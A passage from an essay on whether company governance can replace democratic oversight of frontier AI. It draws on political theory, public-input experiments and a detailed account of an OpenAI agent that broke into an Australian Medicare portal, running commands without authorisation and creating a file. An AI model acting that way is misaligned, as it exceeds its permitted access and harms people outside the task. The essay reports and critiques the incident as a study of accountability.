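Such a pathogen could kill people in any country, and no parliament represents all of them. Australians would have no vote on an American law on frontier AI, just as they have none on the decisions of OpenAI's board. This lack of representation therefore counts against purely national oversight too, though less heavily, because a national parliament represents some of the people at risk.

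The four abilities are less demanding than they look, because the public can have its say indirectly, through a chain of institutions that ends with voters. Voters cannot dismiss a central banker for raising interest rates, but an elected legislature created the central bank, set its aims, questions its governor and can change the law. A private body could also be part of such a chain if a legislature gave it a task and could take the task back. Neither the OpenAI Foundation nor Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has such a mandate.

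Someone might also object that good results matter more than participation. In *Governing in Europe* (1999), the political scientist Fritz Scharpf distinguished input legitimacy, which decisions have when they reflect what the people want, from output legitimacy, which they have when they effectively serve the people's common welfare. A defender of Anthropic could appeal to output legitimacy and argue that if the company's caution keeps people safe, it hardly matters who appointed the trustees.

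Pointing to good results is a weaker defence of company governance than it looks. Scharpf counted elections among the mechanisms that keep those in power working for the common good, so he did not treat good results as a substitute for accountability. Somebody also has to judge the results, and a developer that writes its own risk reports is judging itself. People may also disagree about what counts as a good result. One person would accept some risk of a catastrophe to get new medicines five years earlier, and another would not. A safety team can estimate the risk, but its expertise doesn't settle whose preference should prevail.

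The claim that companies can withdraw what they grant is true only of grants that public law does not protect, which so far includes every major experiment in public participation by an AI developer. Companies can make their commitments harder to reverse. OpenAI, for example, has to warn California's attorney general before the foundation agrees to weaken its special voting rights. But that arrangement protects the power of directors who choose their own successors, and the public has no seat among them. If Anthropic instead gave an assembly of randomly selected citizens a share that elected most of its board, on terms that only a legislature could change, the public would have real control. But that control would depend on courts and legislators upholding it, so Anthropic would have helped to create a democratic institution instead of replacing one.

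The last premise draws on an old idea about freedom. Philip Pettit argued in *Republicanism* (1997) that a slave with a kind master is still unfree, because the master could stop being kind at any time. On this view, people who depend on a developer's goodwill lack control even if that goodwill lasts. Critics can answer that legislatures also repeal protections, and that breaking a popular promise may badly hurt a company. But voters can remove legislators who repeal a protection, while the harm to a company depends on whether its customers care.

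In 2009, for example, Facebook began letting users vote on changes to its site policies and promised to treat the result as binding if 30% of active users took part. In November 2012 it proposed to abolish these votes. About 669,000 people voted on the proposal in December, and 88% of them opposed it. The rule required roughly 300 million voters, so Facebook abolished the votes.

### Companies as private governments

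In *Private Government* (2017), the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson gave the best-known account of unaccountable power inside companies. She argued that government exists wherever some people can give others orders and punish them for disobeying, and that it is private if those under it have no say in how it operates and no standing to demand that it consider their interests. Her main example was the American workplace, where employers can often dismiss people for what they say or do in their free time.

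OpenAI's employees are under private government in Anderson's sense, but Australians who have never used ChatGPT are not, because OpenAI doesn't give them orders. Her theory therefore only partly fits a frontier developer's power over the public. Her list of what can protect people under any government is more useful: the ability to leave, the rule of law, constitutional rights and a voice in decisions. A worker can resign and a customer can cancel, but nobody can opt out of the risk that an AI agent will attack a hospital's computers. Bystanders therefore have to rely on the other three protections, which they get mainly from the state.

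The economist Tyler Cowen, replying to Anderson in the same book, thought she underrated competition, since employers who treat staff badly tend to lose them. Competition does much less for bystanders, because two developers racing to release a model have little reason to seek the approval of people who will not buy it.

The management scholars Andreas Scherer and Guido Palazzo were more hopeful about companies. In articles from 2007 and 2011, they described multinational companies as political actors that provide public services, protect human rights and write rules where governments cannot or will not. They argued that such a company must justify its decisions in open discussion with the people affected, because obeying the law is not enough where the law is weak or missing. Frontier AI developers fit their description well, since they have been setting their own safety thresholds while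 most governments had none.

One example is the Forest Stewardship Council, which certifies timber. Its members vote in three equally weighted chambers, which represent economic, social and environmental interests. Timber companies can leave the council and lose its label, but they cannot rewrite its rules on their own. SAFA, the standards body that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic are planning, would be much easier to defend with a structure like this, though people outside the member organisations would still not have chosen who votes on their behalf.

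Waheed Hussain and Jeffrey Moriarty (2018) objected that Scherer and Palazzo let companies join public discussion as if they were citizens who could hold others to account, when companies should answer to citizens. The objection is especially strong for AI, because a developer often knows more about its models than anyone else involved and can easily end up leading the discussion that is supposed to restrain it.

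### Three attempts to involve the public

Meta's Oversight Board is the most independent of the experiments. Meta, then called Facebook, selected four co-chairs, who helped it choose the other members. It announced the first 20 members in May 2020, including a former Danish prime minister, a Nobel Peace Prize winner and several law professors. The company put $130 million into a trust to pay for the board, so that it could not cut off the money after a ruling it disliked. Users can appeal to the board over Meta's decisions to remove posts or leave them up, and anyone can comment on cases the board accepts.

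The charter of Meta's Oversight Board requires the company to carry out a ruling on a particular post unless doing so could break the law. The board overturned Meta's decisions in four of its first five rulings, in January 2021. But the board's recommendations on general policy don't bind Meta, and the board depends on the company for information. Later in 2021 the board complained that Facebook had not been fully forthcoming about a programme that gave prominent users special treatment. In January 2025 Meta ended its fact-checking programme in the United States and relaxed its rules on hateful content. The board criticised the company in April for making these changes hastily and without showing that it had assessed their effect on human rights. Meta had kept its promise to obey rulings on individual posts, but that promise didn't cover these more important policy decisions.

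In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, asked roughly 1,000 American adults what principles an AI model should follow. Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast more than 38,000 votes on Polis, an online tool in which people add statements and vote on each other's. The researchers removed duplicates and irrelevant statements, selected those with broad support across groups of voters, and rewrote them as a "constitution", a list of principles for training a model. It overlapped by about half with the one Anthropic's staff had written, but put more weight on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities.

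Anthropic then trained one small model on each constitution. The two models performed about equally well on language and mathematics, and the one trained on the public constitution showed less social bias in tests. This is decent evidence that public input doesn't have to make a model worse. But nothing obliged Anthropic to use the result. It added one principle on disability rights to the constitution for Claude 3 in 2024, and in January 2026 it adopted a much longer constitution written by its staff with advice from outside experts.

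In 2023 OpenAI offered ten grants of $100,000 each for experiments in democratic ways of deciding how AI should behave. Nearly 1,000 teams from 113 countries applied. The winners tested methods such as group discussions by video and software that looks for statements on which opposing groups agree. OpenAI had said that the results would not be binding, at least for now. In January 2024 it announced a team to build on the work. In August 2025 it published a survey of about 1,000 people in 19 countries, comparing their views with its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave. OpenAI changed some passages as a result, but it chose the survey questions and decided which changes to make.

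All three experiments concerned what a product should say or show. None of them let the public decide whether a company should train a more powerful model, how much testing it needed or when to release it. No developer has tried giving members of the public a binding vote on a safety decision. The need for expertise does not explain this. Judging a test for biological weapons takes more training than deciding how a chatbot should discuss abortion, but jurors manage complicated fraud trials with the help of expert witnesses.

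### The Medicare breach

In June, an AI agent running without the safeguards that OpenAI puts on its public models broke into an Australian government website. OpenAI did not report the break-in until September, and the incident can be used to compare internal governance with public scrutiny. The agent had been researching medical spending. It first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, then turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. There it found a way to run commands on the server without an account or password, read parts of internal files and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patients' records.

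Most of the dates below come from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament. The dates are in Australian time, so the breach falls on 19 June instead of 18 June.

| Date | Event | Days since the breach |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 19 June | The agent enters the Medicare portal | 0 |
| 12 August, at the latest | OpenAI's security team documents the breach | 54 |
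| 10 September | OpenAI emails a public inbox at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's staff notice the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm that the portal was vulnerable | 88 |
| About 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of the breach | 92 |
| 6 October | OpenAI's chief strategy officer testifies in Sydney | 109 |
| 23 November | The government tables almost 100 pages of correspondence | 157 |

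OpenAI's internal governance deserves credit for finding the breach. The security team came across it in a retrospective review of billions of agent runs, and Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, agreed at the hearing that Australia might never have discovered it otherwise. But the company then waited at least 29 days to tell the victim. OpenAI had a board, a controlling foundation and a safety and security committee throughout that time, but whatever those bodies knew, the structure did not ensure that the right person was warned promptly.

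Kwon appeared before a joint committee of 12 government, opposition and independent members, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. He said OpenAI's staff had treated the breach as a technical matter and wanted to contact their technical counterparts. According to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, he also said the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first, and had since learned that it was better to give a warning "even with partial information".

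At the hearing, OpenAI had to explain itself publicly and on the record to people it had not chosen. Kwon apologised and said OpenAI would now notify victims immediately and update them regularly, and that it was reviewing its agents' tests back to November 2025, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic also conceded in parliament that it was currently up to them whether to report such incidents, according to ČT24's *Austrálie zpřísní dohled nad umělou inteligencí, reaguje na incident spojený s OpenAI*, which cites Reuters. This admission may prove more useful than the apology because it shows legislators that the law lacks a reporting requirement.

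Some of the improvement came before the hearing, so it can't be credited to the hearing. OpenAI had been tightening its monitoring since the attack on Hugging Face in July, and the week before the hearing it told the government of New South Wales about another breach within 48 hours. The publicity in late September probably made that quick warning more likely.

Public scrutiny also exposed a delay within the government. Senator Fatima Payman requested the correspondence, which showed that the news had taken nine days to get from Services Australia's inbox to the prime minister's office. OpenAI's board could not have forced the government to release that correspondence, and an evaluator inside OpenAI would have had no reason to look for the delay.

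### What the inquiry could not compel

Sam Altman did not appear. A separate Senate inquiry had invited him and Dario Amodei to a hearing on 1 October, but both companies stayed away, The Straits Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI will not attend Australian senate AI hearing on October 1* (2026) reported. They cited the late invitation, and the Senate could not force them to come because an Australian committee cannot summon executives who are outside the country, according to the Russian-language report *Альтман и Амодей пропустят слушания в Сенате Австралии по ИИ* (2026). OpenAI sent Kwon to the joint committee five days later because it wanted to repair its relations with Australia, and a developer that did not care about those relations could have sent nobody.

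The committee also had to rely on what the witnesses told it. Kwon said OpenAI had found no cases involving Australian websites beyond those already known. Dave Orr, Anthropic's head of safeguards, said his company had reviewed hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no unauthorised access to Australian government systems. Both statements may well be true, but no Australian official could search the companies' records to check them.

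OpenAI did not face a penalty either. *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News, says it is unclear whether the breach broke any Australian law. The federal police had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime, according to Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. The government was the victim, so it could presumably have made that report itself.

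Prime Minister Anthony Albanese responded on 10 November by accepting all 18 recommendations of a rapid review and announcing the new regulator. Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026) shows that the review recommends only that the government "consider" mandatory reporting with a deadline, and EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that the published text creates no new duty. Albanese went further than the review by promising to include rapid notification in legislated standards, but the government does not plan to introduce the bill until 2027. Until parliament passes it, OpenAI's promise to report promptly remains voluntary.

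### When the government is the problem

Anyone who argues for democratic oversight has to compare real companies with real governments. In September, Services Australia left an email from OpenAI unread for almost 36 hours. Two years earlier, a 2024 audit by the ANAO, the national audit office, had found the agency's arrangements for managing cyber incidents only "partly effective", according to GovTech Review's *Some agencies unprepared for a significant cyber incident* (2024). The agency agreed to all ten of the audit's recommendations.

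The Australian government has also been less open than it wants OpenAI to be. It published the rapid review's recommendations but not its findings, and Albanese suggested that this was for national security. That may be justified, since the findings could help someone attack other government websites. But voters have to trust the government's judgment, much as they would have to trust a developer that said publishing a test result would be dangerous.

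Regulatory capture is another risk, because Australia wants investment from the companies it plans to regulate. Some of its security agencies also want OpenAI and Anthropic to train models in the country so that the government gains "access and influence". Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, met Altman in September, about a week before the government received formal notice of the breach. There is no evidence that these interests softened the response to OpenAI, but they could make a future minister reluctant to fine a company that is about to build a data centre.

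Governments can also act arbitrarily. The order that cut foreigners off from two of Anthropic's models in June came from an official appointed by an elected president, so it had some democratic authority. But democratic oversight also requires that the public know the reasons for an order, that legislators be able to question them, and that courts be able to overturn the order if it is unlawful. Members of Congress asked questions about the June order and a customer sued, but the administration never published its evidence and withdrew the order before a court could rule. Later that month, OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 in response to only a request, according to Bernama's *OpenAI Limits Release Of New Model After US Government Request* (2026), so there was no order for a court to review.

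The question is harder when voters elect a government that doesn't want to restrain developers. Trump rejected a slowdown in September, and Anthropic delayed its next model anyway. This delay doesn't seem undemocratic. A company needs some authority to expose millions of people to danger, because doing so takes a decision away from the public, but it doesn't need permission to refrain from building something dangerous. Democratic oversight in this sense sets a minimum level of caution, which companies are free to exceed. That freedom has limits, because withholding a model can also hurt people, such as patients in a hospital that relies on it.

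These faults don't give a company's trustees the authority that the government lacks, but they do make it unwise to give one minister all the authority. In Australia, the audit office, the senator who asked for the papers and the opposition members of the committee all put pressure on the government as well as on OpenAI. To match this, a company would need insiders who could publish its correspondence against the chief executive's wishes.

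### Replacing oversight, filling in and making it possible

A company's internal governance could replace democratic oversight, leaving the public no further role. It could also fill in until a government is ready to act, or make oversight possible by giving public institutions what they need to do their work. The argument from the four premises rules out only replacement.

Companies' internal controls can replace democratic oversight even if nobody proposes it. Few executives openly do, and Altman told the G7 leaders not to leave their responsibilities to companies like his. But if legislators decide the White House Accord has dealt with the problem and stop working on a law, only the companies' internal controls will remain.

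Company governance is easier to defend as a stopgap than as a replacement for democratic oversight. Australia had no reporting rule in September, and its citizens were better off with OpenAI's late and misdirected email than with nothing. Since then OpenAI has promised to notify victims immediately, and Anthropic told the committee it would notify the authorities "within a matter of days, or sooner". The two promises differ, and neither company is obliged to keep its promise. Companies can also define reportable events to suit themselves. When Reuters revealed the earlier incident on a German wiki site, OpenAI replied that the industry did "not yet have a clear standard" for reporting misbehaviour by models, according to Citizen Digital's *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency*.

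A company whose own governance is only a stand-in for regulation should want a law to replace it. OpenAI and Anthropic both told the Australian committee that they would welcome mandatory reporting. That principle is easy to support, so their response to the 2027 bill will be a better test of whether they want such a law. A company could still lobby for a reporting deadline of 30 days instead of three, or for a definition that excludes incidents during training. That exclusion would have excused OpenAI from reporting some of the year's worst cases.

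Companies are most useful when they make oversight possible, because governments need them to keep records, disclose incidents and be able to stop when ordered. OpenAI could reconstruct what its agent did in June only because it had kept the records. By October it was spending more than $500,000 a day to search about 50 petabytes of data for similar incidents, using around 7,000 specialised chips. Few regulators could afford that, but a law could require developers to keep such records and answer a regulator's questions about them. For disclosure, a company needs a named person who knows which official to call at night. And if a government orders a developer to halt a training run, the staff on duty must have a tested way to do it.

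*Responsive Regulation* (1992), by Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite, describes enforced self-regulation, a way to combine a company's knowledge with the state's authority. Each company writes rules for its own operations, and a regulator approves them or sends them back. The company's compliance staff check whether it follows the rules. If managers overrule the compliance staff, the head of compliance must tell the regulator. The regulator audits the compliance staff and can take the company to court for breaking the rules it wrote. Enforcement starts with persuasion and warnings and can go as far as revoking the company's licence.

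Suppose OpenAI had been under such a system in August, with an approved rule requiring it to warn victims within three days. The security team documents the breach by 12 August. If managers decide to wait for more facts, the head of compliance must tell the regulator, who can call Services Australia directly. The warning would have arrived in mid-August instead of on 10 September. California can already penalise a developer for ignoring its own safety framework, but no official has to approve the framework first.

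Ayres and Braithwaite knew that a regulator who works so closely with companies might start to see things their way. They proposed bringing in public-interest groups that would see the same information as the regulator, take part in negotiations and be able to sue if the regulator did nothing. For frontier AI, such groups would need expert staff and permission to see confidential material. The regulator would need experts too. After Albanese's announcement, the head of the Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, asked, "Where are those people in the plan?" (Information Age, *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, 2026).

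Australia's proposals contain several of these elements, including independent tests by its AI Safety Institute. The government is also considering a crime of "failure to prevent", which would apply when a model does harm after the company failed to take reasonable steps. The threat of prosecution could discourage developers from searching their own records, since they cannot report problems they have not found. According to Head Topics, companies that report in time can expect some protection from penalties. For that protection to work, the law would also have to treat a failure to look as a failure to take reasonable steps. Otherwise OpenAI, which reviewed its agents' runs, would be at greater risk of prosecution than a developer that never reviewed them.
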